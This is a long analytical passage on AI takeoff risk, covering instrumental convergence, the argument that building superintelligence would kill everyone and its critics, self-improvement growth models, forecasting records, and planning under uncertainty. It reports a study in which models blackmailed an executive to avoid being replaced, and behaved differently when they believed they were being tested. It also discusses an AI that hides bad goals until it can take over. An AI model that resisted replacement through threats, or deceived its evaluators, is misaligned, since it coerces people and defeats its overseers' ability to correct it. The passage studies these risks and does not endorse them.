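
### Means that suit almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed such a method. He argued that a machine built only to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being switched off and try to acquire more computers, because it would win no games while off and more games with more computers. Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek some of the same means. He listed survival, keeping the same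 goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources among these means.

The argument has four premises:

1. The system has a final goal and chooses its actions by how well they serve that goal.
2. For most final goals, surviving and having more resources make success more likely.
3. The system is intelligent enough to see this.
4. Nothing else, such as a competing goal or the cost of the attempt, outweighs the advantage.
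5. So the system will try to survive and to gain resources, whatever its final goal is.

The first premise does not fit every intelligent system. In his *Book Review* of a 2025 book on the subject, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that intelligent people and current AI systems spend little time steering towards chosen outcomes. They mostly follow habits and let things play out, which makes sense for a mind with limited resources. He adds that a sufficiently advanced mind without those limits would steer. If he is right, the premise becomes more accurate as machines improve, and evidence from today's machines may understate the danger.

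A small example shows why the second premise is about most goals. Suppose a robot is standing at a fork. The left corridor leads to one room, where the robot will be switched off permanently. The right corridor leads to three rooms, each containing something different. If each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the best one for the robot's goal, going right is the better choice three times out of four. With 99 rooms on the right, it is better 99 times out of 100. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind in their 2021 paper *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*.

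The weak point is the assumption that goals are "equally likely", because developers do not choose a machine's goals at random. They might train it to finish a small task and then stop, and such a machine would have much less use for survival. The mathematics shows that seeking power would be common among machines with randomly chosen goals, but whether it will be common among trained machines depends on how training works.

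The third premise is easy to grant for a superintelligence, but the fourth is harder to grant. Seizing resources takes effort and makes enemies, and an agent that is not much stronger than its neighbours may do better by trading with them. Very intelligent beings may also lack the desire or talent to control everyone else's affairs. Nielsen noted, for example, that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. He also wrote that humans and bacteria can both be considered the dominant species on Earth because they mostly do not compete for the same things.

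A defender could reply that Feynman was one man among billions, and that being president would have helped him little with physics. A machine would be in a different position if it could take control easily and could always use more resources to further its goal at least a little. Instrumental convergence is therefore most plausible for powerful agents with open-ended goals. It gives some idea of what those agents will do even if nobody knows what they ultimately want.

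### The easy call and its critics

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this reasoning to predict that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI, and Soares is its president. They admit that they don't know when or how this would happen. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, they write that "pathways are harder to predict than endpoints", and they describe the fate of humanity as an "easy call".

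The argument is roughly this:

1. Developers train AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs look right, and this gives them little control over what the system ends up wanting.
2. So a superintelligence trained in this way will almost certainly want something that differs from what people want.
3. Whatever it wants, it can get more of it by using the resources that people need to live.
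4. It will be able to take those resources.
5. So people will die.

AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) illustrates the first two steps with sweeteners. Natural selection favoured people who sought out energy-rich food, but it produced people who like sweet tastes, and they later invented sucralose, which has no calories. For the third step, it points out that most people wish orangutans no harm but still clear their forests for land. For the fourth, it uses chess again. Nobody can predict which moves the program Stockfish will play, but it will beat any human.

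Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can predict an AI's preferences in practice, and they use this as a premise in a prediction. This is less odd than it sounds. In the book's online *Resources for Part II*, they explain that an outcome can be more predictable than the path to it because many paths lead to the same place. The probability of an outcome is

P(outcome) = Σ P(path) × P(outcome | path)

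where the last term is the probability of the outcome if events take that path. Suppose that there are 1,000 equally likely paths. Any single detailed story then has only a 0.1 percent chance of being right, but if 950 of the paths end in the same way, that ending has a 95 percent chance.

Critics dispute the figure of 950. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that training controls an AI's goals more tightly than evolution controls ours. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what a person learns in life. Training directly adjusts every connection in the network, so they think it is more like upbringing. We can predict fairly reliably that someone raised in a culture where everybody thinks lending money at interest is immoral will think so too.

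Barnett and colleagues also expect developers to have time to correct mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that engineers will get only one try, because they can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a large range between powerless and all-powerful. For example, nobody could easily shut Microsoft down, but it could not take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through that range too, and people could find and fix problems on the way. Clara Collier, the critic answered in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, similarly argues that the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book depends on a sharp break between the first dangerous system and earlier ones.

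Their most general complaint is that the theory makes no predictions that anyone can test before it is too late. They want it to predict something about earlier systems, and do not ask for a hostile superintelligence as evidence. One reader objected that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, and that a logical argument can be sound without an experiment. Logic can show that the argument's form is valid, but it cannot settle the first premise alone, because that premise is a claim about what training does to real systems.

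The critics have a stronger case against the book's certainty than against its method. The claim that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours is about probability, so the small number of acceptable preferences supports it only if training is not much more likely to produce them than the others. If training steers AIs toward acceptable preferences reasonably well, the chance of disaster could be far below the book's near-certainty and still be alarming. Mowshowitz accepts the thesis with the word "probably" added. Another reader noted that human-like motives would not be reassuring either, because a single person who became superintelligent might also do terrible things.

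### Whether good behaviour is evidence

The philosopher John Danaher argued that, if some warnings about AI are right, watching how AI systems behave cannot settle the question. His 2015 paper *Why AI Doomsayers are Like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* discusses what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. An AI with bad goals might behave well while it is weak, because it knows that people would otherwise change it or switch it off, and attack only when it is strong enough to win. If so, good behaviour during testing does not show that the system is safe.

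Danaher compared this to a move in the philosophy of religion. Some suffering seems to serve no purpose, and many people take this as evidence against a good God. Sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons we cannot understand. But once we accept such reasons, we can no longer infer much from anything God appears to do, and for all we know God has good reasons to deceive us. Similarly, if a machine may have hidden purposes behind everything it does, we can learn nothing from its record. Danaher thought this might reduce the doomsayers' position to absurdity or be a further reason to join them.

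Barnett and colleagues make a similar point with the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker could be generous or could be planning to poison everyone. Many motives fit the behaviour, but it would be silly to suspect a plot without specific evidence.

The best reply is that the treacherous turn makes only some evidence useless. How much a piece of good behaviour should change our minds depends on how likely it was under each explanation:

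odds of safe to deceptive afterwards = odds before × P(good behaviour | safe) / P(good behaviour | deceptive)

Suppose the odds are 4 to 1 that a system is safe. If a deceptive system would pass an ordinary test as reliably as a safe one, a pass leaves the odds at 4 to 1. Now suppose we can make the system believe that nobody is watching, and that a deceptive system would then misbehave half the time, while a safe one never would. Each pass now doubles the odds, so five independent passes raise them to 128 to 1.

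The colleague with the cookies differs from the machine because we know a lot about colleagues from other sources, including that very few of them are poisoners. We also know that developers train chatbots to sound friendly, so a friendly answer is likely whatever is happening inside the system. Tests that a deceptive system would fail can still give us evidence, which answers Danaher's broadest worry. But a superintelligence might recognize all five tests, in which case its passes would not be independent and would barely change the odds that it is deceptive.

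### A test with blackmail

The book's accompanying material cites experiments by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, as evidence that AI systems have strange drives. Aengus Lynch and colleagues reported them in *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025). They gave 16 models from several developers control of email at fictional companies and looked for harmful behaviour. In one scenario, they instructed the model to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that the company was moving away from that goal, that an executive planned to replace the model that day, and that he was having an affair.

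Many models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. When the experimenters removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, blackmail almost disappeared. Instrumental convergence predicts this pattern, since a model that no longer runs cannot pursue any goal.

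Some models also resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement without any conflict over goals, which fits less well. If a successor will pursue the same goal, a system that pursues only that goal has little reason to resist being replaced. The models may have been imitating people, or machines in stories, who fight for their lives. Barnett and colleagues take this view of the book's evidence in general, saying that the behaviour it lists is human rather than alien.

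The experimenters also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs where it said it was being evaluated. This is a small-scale example of the difficulty Danaher described, although a model might also reasonably think a threat in a pretend office harms nobody.

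The study does not show how often AI systems would do such things in ordinary use, because the experimenters designed the scenario to leave the models few alternatives. It is even weaker evidence about a superintelligence. These models got their goal from a paragraph of instructions, and their only leverage was an embarrassing email. A superintelligence might have goals that nobody wrote down and better ways to avoid replacement. It might also recognize that the office was fake and behave well during the test, so even a blackmail rate of zero would not show that it was safe.

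## Forecasting when a takeoff comes and how fast it goes

Instrumental convergence gives some idea of what a powerful machine would do, but not of when anyone will build one. A planner needs at least a rough date, because a ten-year research programme will finish too late if the takeoff begins in five. A planner also needs a rough speed, because people can correct more mistakes during a slow takeoff. Forecasters have mostly estimated the date from trends and expert opinion. They have estimated the speed from mathematical models of Good's feedback loop, in which machines design better machines.

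### A simple model of the loop

Let A be the capability of AI systems and I the total amount of AI research that anyone has done so far. The simplest model has two equations:

A = Iʳ

rate of new research = k × A

In the first equation, r measures how much capability increases with research. If r is 2, doubling the total research makes the systems four times as capable, and if r is 0.5, it makes them only about 1.4 times as capable. The second equation assumes that AI systems do the research themselves, so systems that are twice as capable do it twice as fast. The constant k sets the overall pace.

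For A to double, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, but the systems now work twice as fast. The time per doubling changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^−(1 − 1/r)

If r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and each doubling is quicker than the last. The table assumes the first doubling takes one year. Ten doublings make the systems about a thousand times as capable.

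| r | First four doublings, in years | Ten doublings, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1,023 |
| 0.9 | 1, 1.08, 1.17, 1.26 | 14.5 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 1, 0.89, 0.79, 0.71 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 1, 0.71, 0.50, 0.35 | 3.3 |

With r = 2, the doubling times never add up to more than about 3.4 years, so capability in the model becomes infinite at that point. The model is the growth equation from the first section, X′ = gXᵠ, with φ = 2 − 1/r. Sandberg takes such infinities as a sign that the model leaves out something that will become important near that date. He adds that a model can still be useful before then, since theories of gravity also contain singularities.

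Whether r is above or below 1 matters less than it seems to. A loop with r = 0.9 gradually slows, but it still produces a thousandfold gain in 14.5 years. A loop with r = 1.2 is formally explosive and takes 6.3 years to produce the same gain. Estimating how much time there is also requires knowing how long the first doubling takes, because every figure in the last column is proportional to it.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, worked out a richer version in 1985, which Sandberg summarizes. It starts when machines become about as good as people at computer science. Money then buys machine researchers, and the more researchers there are, the faster computing gets cheaper. Suppose that computing power per dollar at first doubles every four years, and that each year's spending could at first buy as many machine researchers as there are human ones. The model then reaches infinity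 in 4.6 years. With a tenth of the spending it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. The model counts these years from the arrival of such machines, so it forecasts how fast a takeoff would go but not when it would start.

### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the research behind them has grown. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. On average, the training time halved about every nine months.

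The research is harder to count. If total research doubled seven times in those years, r is 9.5/7, or about 1.4. But if that count left out some of the computing power used in experiments, and research really doubled eleven times, r is about 0.9 and the loop fizzles out.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence in a 2025 paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* A software intelligence explosion is one driven by better algorithms alone, without more or better chips. They thought r could well be above 1. According to a forum post called *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, earlier estimates put a substantial probability on r exceeding 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The post also argues that the data are weak and the models behind the estimates are badly specified, and it recommends experiments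 to settle the question.

Davidson and Tom Houlden turned guesses of this kind into a forecast in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They supposed that AI systems had just become able to automate AI research. They guessed that automation would at first speed up progress by a factor of 2 to 32, that there was a 60 percent chance progress would then accelerate further, and that software could become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times as efficient before it reached its limits. They ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges.

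In about 60 percent of the runs, at least three years of AI progress happened within a year. At least ten years of progress happened within a year in about 20 percent of runs, and within four months in about 10 percent. These percentages are only as reliable as the guesses behind them. Davidson and Houlden built a website where readers can enter their own guesses, and someone who doubts that progress would accelerate will get a slower takeoff from the same model.

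### Reasons to expect slower growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that nobody has justified growth assumptions this strong. He points to a model of Bostrom's in which a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Such growth would have to continue until machines exceeded people in intelligence by about as much as people exceed mice. Thorstad says a few suggestive considerations are not enough to support such an extraordinary claim.

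His example of a trend that did not last is the growth of the human population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to the population's growth and found that the population would become infinite in 2026 if the trend continued. The curve fit well at the time, but growth began to fall below it around 1970. The United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

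Thorstad's main reason to expect the same of AI is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research. Thorstad thinks even a small decline in productivity would become very large over many cycles of self-improvement.

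The feedback model already includes this effect. For any value of r, each doubling of capability takes more research than the last. If r is 2, it takes 1.41 times as much, but the systems do research twice as fast, so research speeds up faster than it gets harder. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times in that period. With an eighteenfold fall in productivity, each doubling then took only about 14 percent more research than the one before, which corresponds to an r of about 5. Progress in chips did not explode, because a chip with twice as many transistors does not make its designers twice as productive. Thorstad's argument holds for a loop with a low r or a weak link from capability back to research, but diminishing returns alone do not show that AI has either.

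His argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If a share f of the research process becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole process speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If f is 0.9, the speed-up cannot exceed 10, however large s becomes. The remaining tenth might include building a chip factory or waiting for an experiment to finish. A tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of progress into one, but the pace would then stop rising unless someone removed the bottleneck.

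Hardware is also close to its physical limits. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. This is one reason people who expect a fast takeoff have turned to software, where nobody knows how close the limits are.

Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and similar tasks. How much this matters depends on the scale used to measure the gains. Under the Elo system, a 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A linear gain of 40 points a year therefore increases a program's odds against a fixed opponent exponentially, by a factor of about 1.26 each year. Thorstad is right, though, that people who predict a thousandfold increase in intelligence should say what they are measuring. The number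 of transistors on a chip increased by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent.

Thorstad makes a similar complaint about the philosopher David Chalmers, who supported the idea of an explosion by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Chalmers thought a fairly small difference in ability explained why Turing invented the computer and the average person invents nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of the field, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. The same objection applies to estimates of r, because they describe past research and r could fall as the systems approach the limits of what software can do.

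### Whether the loop sustains itself today

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would accelerate even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their basic model, better algorithms affect the search for further improvements in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI systems more capable, which helps with the search. Acceleration sustains itself if

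direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1 percent. Suppose the direct effect is 0.3, a 1 percent improvement in algorithms makes systems 0.5 percent more capable, and a 1 percent gain in capability helps systems find improvements 1 percent faster. The sum is 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8, so growth eventually slows down. If the systems become more useful to researchers and the same gain in capability helps them find improvements 1.6 percent faster, the sum is 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.1, so growth speeds up.

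In this model, there might not be an intelligence explosion even if machines do all the research. The sum can still be below 1 if ideas become hard enough to find, or if the machines have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. Good, by contrast, wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion once machines could design better machines.

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. From what engineers report about their own work, they estimate that each point has added about 9 percent since the release of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. Over ten points, 9 percent compounds to a 2.4-fold gain in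 productivity, and 15 percent to a fourfold gain.

They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but has been getting stronger, and they do not rule out that it will pass the threshold soon. They call the calculation rough, and engineers may misjudge how much a tool speeds them up. Acceleration could also be narrow. AI systems might become very good at the kinds of optimization that AI research rewards without improving as fast at other work, in which case the effect on the rest of the economy would be much smaller.

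Anthropic's figures show that AI can take over a lot of research without a matching increase in speed. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of the pace. This is consistent with the bottleneck formula, because even if Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly, the other 74 percent would take as long as before, and the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The 26 percent is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

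A self-improvement loop that had started to sustain itself might be hard to notice. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a number that works like the reproduction number of a disease. Above 1, the effects of each improvement grow from one generation of systems to the next, and below 1 they die away. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees acceleration. In the simple model with r = 1.2, a doubling time of 12 months shrinks to 10.7 months and then to 9.5, and ordinary variation between AI systems could easily hide a change of that size. People could also mistake fast progress for a self-sustaining loop when it has another cause, such as companies continuing to buy more chips.

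### The long history of growth

Hanson looked instead for sudden changes in the speed of past growth. Sandberg reports that Hanson found that estimates of world economic output over the last two million years fit a sequence of three growth modes, which correspond roughly to hunting, farming and industry. Output grew at a fairly steady rate within each mode, doubling every 224,000 years in the first, every 909 years in the second and every 6.3 years in the third. Each change to a new mode took less time than one doubling in the old one.

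Farming sped up economic growth by a factor of about 250, and industry sped it up by a further factor of about 140. If another change brought a similar jump, the world economy would double every nine to sixteen days. If each period of growth lasts for about the same number of doublings, the next change should come in the twenty-first century.

Two jumps are very little evidence for a third. Still, this history gives some reason to doubt models in which growth accelerates smoothly, because growth hardly accelerated within each mode. Someone in 1700 who extended the trend of the previous thousand years would not have predicted the industrial revolution. Similarly, steady growth today is only weak evidence against a jump.

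Hanson was less convinced by Vinge's analogy between the rise of human thought and the arrival of faster machines. In 1998 he read it as a claim that progress speeds up when processors do, and he raised two problems. First, progress had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years, although human brains ran no faster. Second, computers had become enormously faster over the last century without much effect on the rate of progress. The first problem suggests that how people organize and share knowledge can matter as much as how fast they think. The second is less serious for a prediction about machines that do research, since the computers of 1998 mostly did calculations for human researchers.

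### How well people have forecast AI

Forecasts of the date have a longer record than forecasts of speed, and the record is poor. Good's ultraintelligent machine did not arrive in the twentieth century. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 still has about four years left. He named specific years because a friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results "within thirty years" for thirty years. He based the window on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

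Vinge also described what people should expect to see if he was wrong. At a 1992 workshop, most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more than most people believed. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, computer hardware might stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody would be able to automate its design. Processor clock speeds did stall in the mid-2000s, but manufacturers kept putting more transistors on each chip and running more processors side by side.

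In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala report on 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Poor results are to be expected, because nobody has been able to practice forecasting human-level AI the way weather forecasters practice, by finding out every morning whether yesterday's forecast was right.

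Some members of the circle that debated Vinge's idea in 1998 had made predictions in 1995. Seven futurists, including Szabo and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, estimated when people would have indefinitely long lives and self-reproducing machines that consume asteroids. Drexler's predictions were the least accurate. He expected that by 2026 people would be able to build almost anything atom by atom, revive bodies frozen after death and copy minds into computers. He also expected a substantial part of the economy to lie outside the solar system by then. He had done better in 1986, when he foresaw a worldwide hypertext system several years before the Web.

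The programmer Dan Luu graded several well-known futurists in *futurist predictions*. Ray Kurzweil, who did more than anyone else after Vinge to popularize the singularity, got 7 percent of his predictions right. Luu attributes this partly to Kurzweil's assumption that exponential trends must continue and partly to his habit of overstating the facts in his own favour. The forecasters who did relatively well had studied particular subjects in detail.

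These people mostly expected too much too soon, but recent forecasters have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, gave it a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results in July 2025. So adding twenty years to every forecast isn't a safe way to correct for past errors.

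### Recent forecasts

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times. In its 2016 survey, the median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within 40 years. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the combined forecast was a 50 percent chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2022 survey, that date was 2060.

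The 2023 survey also asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast did not reach 50 percent until 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for tasks, though the two dates should be close because occupations are made up of tasks. Since a small change of wording moved the answer that far, the researchers probably don't have a definite date in mind.

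*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, gives newer figures. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a system would have to outperform at least 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that most of the panel does agree before 2100, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. An expert who held both median views would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at only about 40 percent, because the 2050 date marks the halfway point of the 80 percent chance.

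The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, made a much bolder prediction in its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent by about the end of 2027. Early in 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. If that ratio held, the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 would become 51, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. The delay would be longer if AI sped up AI research less than the scenario assumes, because most of the scenario's speed comes from this feedback loop in its later stages.

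The group published predictions that others could check within a year and reported where they failed. Most of the earlier forecasters in this record did neither. But the grade covers only 2025, when people still did most of the research, so it gives little evidence of how fast things would go once machines took over that work.

### Date, speed and consequences

Forecasts of a takeoff's date, speed and consequences need different evidence. If 2030 passes without machines smarter than humans, Vinge's date will have been wrong, but instrumental convergence will be no less plausible than before. Nor would the arrival of such machines on time show that he was right about the opaque wall.

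There is some indirect evidence about speed, such as estimates of r and the pace of research at AI companies. All of it comes from a period in which people still direct the research, so a forecaster has to assume that the same relationships will hold after people stop directing it. A takeoff could also surprise people even if nothing had accelerated. Sandberg describes a model, based on an idea of Yudkowsky's, in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate from a very low level. People barely notice differences between stupid machines, so progress seems slow until the machines pass through the narrow range of human ability, and then it seems sudden.

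Some of Vinge's predictions about the approach to a singularity can already be checked, including that automation would replace higher and higher levels of job and that radical ideas would become commonplace more quickly. Hanson forecast the consequences with an economic model in which machines at first make human workers more valuable and later become cheap enough to replace them. In the model, the economy then doubles in months, and wages fall along with the price of computers. Whether people become richer depends on whether they keep their share of the capital. Economists can check the model's assumptions against what automation has done so far, but they cannot check its result, because no economy has ever had such machines. Nor can anyone yet check other forecasts about the world after a singularity, including the prediction that everyone will die. A good record on dates or benchmarks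 is therefore at most weak evidence that a forecaster is right about what comes afterwards.

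## How to plan when only part of the outcome can be foreseen

In 1998 Bostrom pointed out that if the unpredictability thesis were true, people would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well. He doubted the thesis, and the arguments for it support only a weak version. But planners are still ignorant of a great deal, and some kinds of ignorance harm plans more than others.

### When unknown effects cancel

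The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), describes two ways of not knowing the long-run effects of an act. She calls the first simple cluelessness. If you stop to help an old woman across the road, you both continue on your way at slightly different times, which delays other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child is conceived. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly an effect of your stopping.

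These effects persist and are unlikely to cancel out. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, each worth +1 or −1 at random. The typical size of their sum grows with the square root of their number, so it will be about 100. If the help itself is worth 1, the unknown effects will almost certainly outweigh it, and you can't be much more than 50 percent sure that helping will turn out better than walking on.

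You can still have a good reason to help someone. Any story in which helping them leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century is matched by an equally plausible one in which walking past them does. Both stories deserve the same probability, so they cancel out in the expected value (the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities), leaving the value of the help itself.

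The philosopher James Lenman objects to giving two possibilities equal probability just because we have no evidence for either. That rule can give contradictory probabilities when the possibilities can be divided up in different ways, as in the earlier example of survival and extinction. Greaves replies that statisticians make a similar assumption when they interpret medical trials, so anyone who rejects the rule completely should also reject their doctor's advice. She thinks the rule is safe where each story has an exact counterpart.

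Suppose the strong unpredictability thesis is true, and a town is deciding whether to buy a generator for its hospital. The generator may have enormous effects after the singularity, but nobody has any reason to expect good ones more than bad ones. These possibilities cancel out, so the town should buy the generator if it expects enough power cuts before the singularity. Even total ignorance of the post-singularity world would therefore defeat only plans whose whole benefit comes after the singularity, and Bostrom's inference is correct about those plans.

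### When there are reasons on both sides

People do know a little about what might happen after a singularity, and this creates a different problem, called complex cluelessness. There are some reasons to think that an act's unforeseen effects will tend to be better than those of the alternative, other reasons to think they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. The nets save children's lives, which also changes the size of the population, and the effects of that change could be larger than the direct benefit. There are serious arguments that the world has too many people and others that it has too few, and they don't cancel out because they aren't symmetrical.

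Vinge's advice about the singularity has the same difficulty. In his talk at the Accelerating Change conference, he favoured intelligence amplification, which means using computers or biology to make people smarter. He hoped it would let researchers keep up as events approached a runaway, and that many thoughtful people could then watch what was happening and give advice. His friend Mike Gannis argued the opposite, that humans carry millions of years of "bloody baggage" from evolution, while machines that engineers design from scratch could be much less destructive. Vinge accepted that this was a real danger. He suggested encouraging public research and spreading the benefits as widely as possible, because he thought humanity as a whole was wiser than any small group. That might reduce the danger, but we still would not know whether amplified humans would be safer than machines.

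One way to represent this kind of doubt is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose that, after allowing for its cost, a programme of intelligence amplification would change the chance of a good outcome by anything from −3 to +5 percentage points, and the evidence doesn't favour any particular figure in that range. Greaves considers three rules for such cases:

- An act is permissible unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range. Both funding the programme and leaving it alone are then permissible.
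- An act is permissible only if no alternative is better on any probability in the range. Neither choice is then permissible.
- When the probabilities disagree, there is no fact about whether the act is permissible.

She thinks the third rule best explains why such decisions feel so uncomfortable. But none of the three rules favours doing nothing, because leaving the programme alone is also a choice with unknown effects, and it has the same status under each rule as funding the programme. Complex cluelessness can therefore leave a planner with no reason to prefer either acting or not acting.

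Greaves is not sure how serious the problem is. People face such conflicting reasons when choosing a university course or deciding whether to have children, and governments do when deciding whether to go to war. Most people use their judgement and accept that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. If this is sensible in everyday life, it may be for larger decisions too.

In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) explore whether people who cannot tell which option will have the best consequences can still decide rationally. They distinguish procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reaches a decision, from substantive rationality, which concerns the option they choose. For example, a traveller who asks two locals for directions and follows the advice they agree on has decided sensibly, even if both locals were wrong. Clueless people can likewise use heuristics,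 which are simple rules for deciding. But we trust the rule about asking locals because it has usually worked, and no rule has a record of success with singularities.

### A plan for two speeds

Not knowing which future will happen does much less harm if a planner knows what each plan would achieve in each possible future. Suppose a government has to prepare for a takeoff that could be fast or slow. Plan A pays for things that must be ready beforehand, such as secure laboratories and tested ways of shutting systems down. Plan B pays for things that take years to produce results, such as training inspectors and negotiating treaties. Plan C does some of each. The scores in the table show how well each plan would work.

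| Plan | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: prepare for a fast takeoff | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| B: prepare for a slow takeoff | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| C: mixed | 7 | 6 | 3 |

Regret is the difference between the best score available in a given future and the score of the chosen plan. If the government chooses C, its regret is 10 − 7 = 3 in a fast takeoff and 8 − 6 = 2 in a slow one. The largest possible regret is therefore 3 for C, compared with 6 for A and 10 for B. A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret will choose C, and it needs no probabilities to do so.

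If the government has a probability p that the takeoff will be fast, it can compare expected values instead:

A = 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p

B = 0p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 8p

C = 7p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + p

C beats B when p is above 2/9, or about 22 percent, and beats A when p is below 4/7, or about 57 percent. Forecasters who put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30 percent and at 50 percent can therefore still agree on C. But if their estimates range from 10 to 70 percent, they will disagree about the plan, because B is best at 10 percent and A is best at 70.

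C is a robust plan, meaning it does acceptably well across many possible futures even if it is best in none of them. It is robust because combining the two kinds of preparation reduces their value only slightly. But some preparations, like a bridge, are useless when half finished. If C scored only 4 in each future, it would never have the highest expected value, because A would beat it whenever p was above 1/4 and B would beat it whenever p was below 1/2.

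Minimizing the largest regret also has the problem that adding a plan nobody adopts can change the choice between the others. Suppose someone proposes plan D, which prepares only for a fast takeoff and scores 16 if it happens and 0 otherwise. The best score in a fast takeoff is now 16, so C's largest regret rises to 9, while A's stays at 6 and D's is 8. The rule now recommends A instead of C. Comparing expected values avoids this problem but requires a probability for a fast takeoff.

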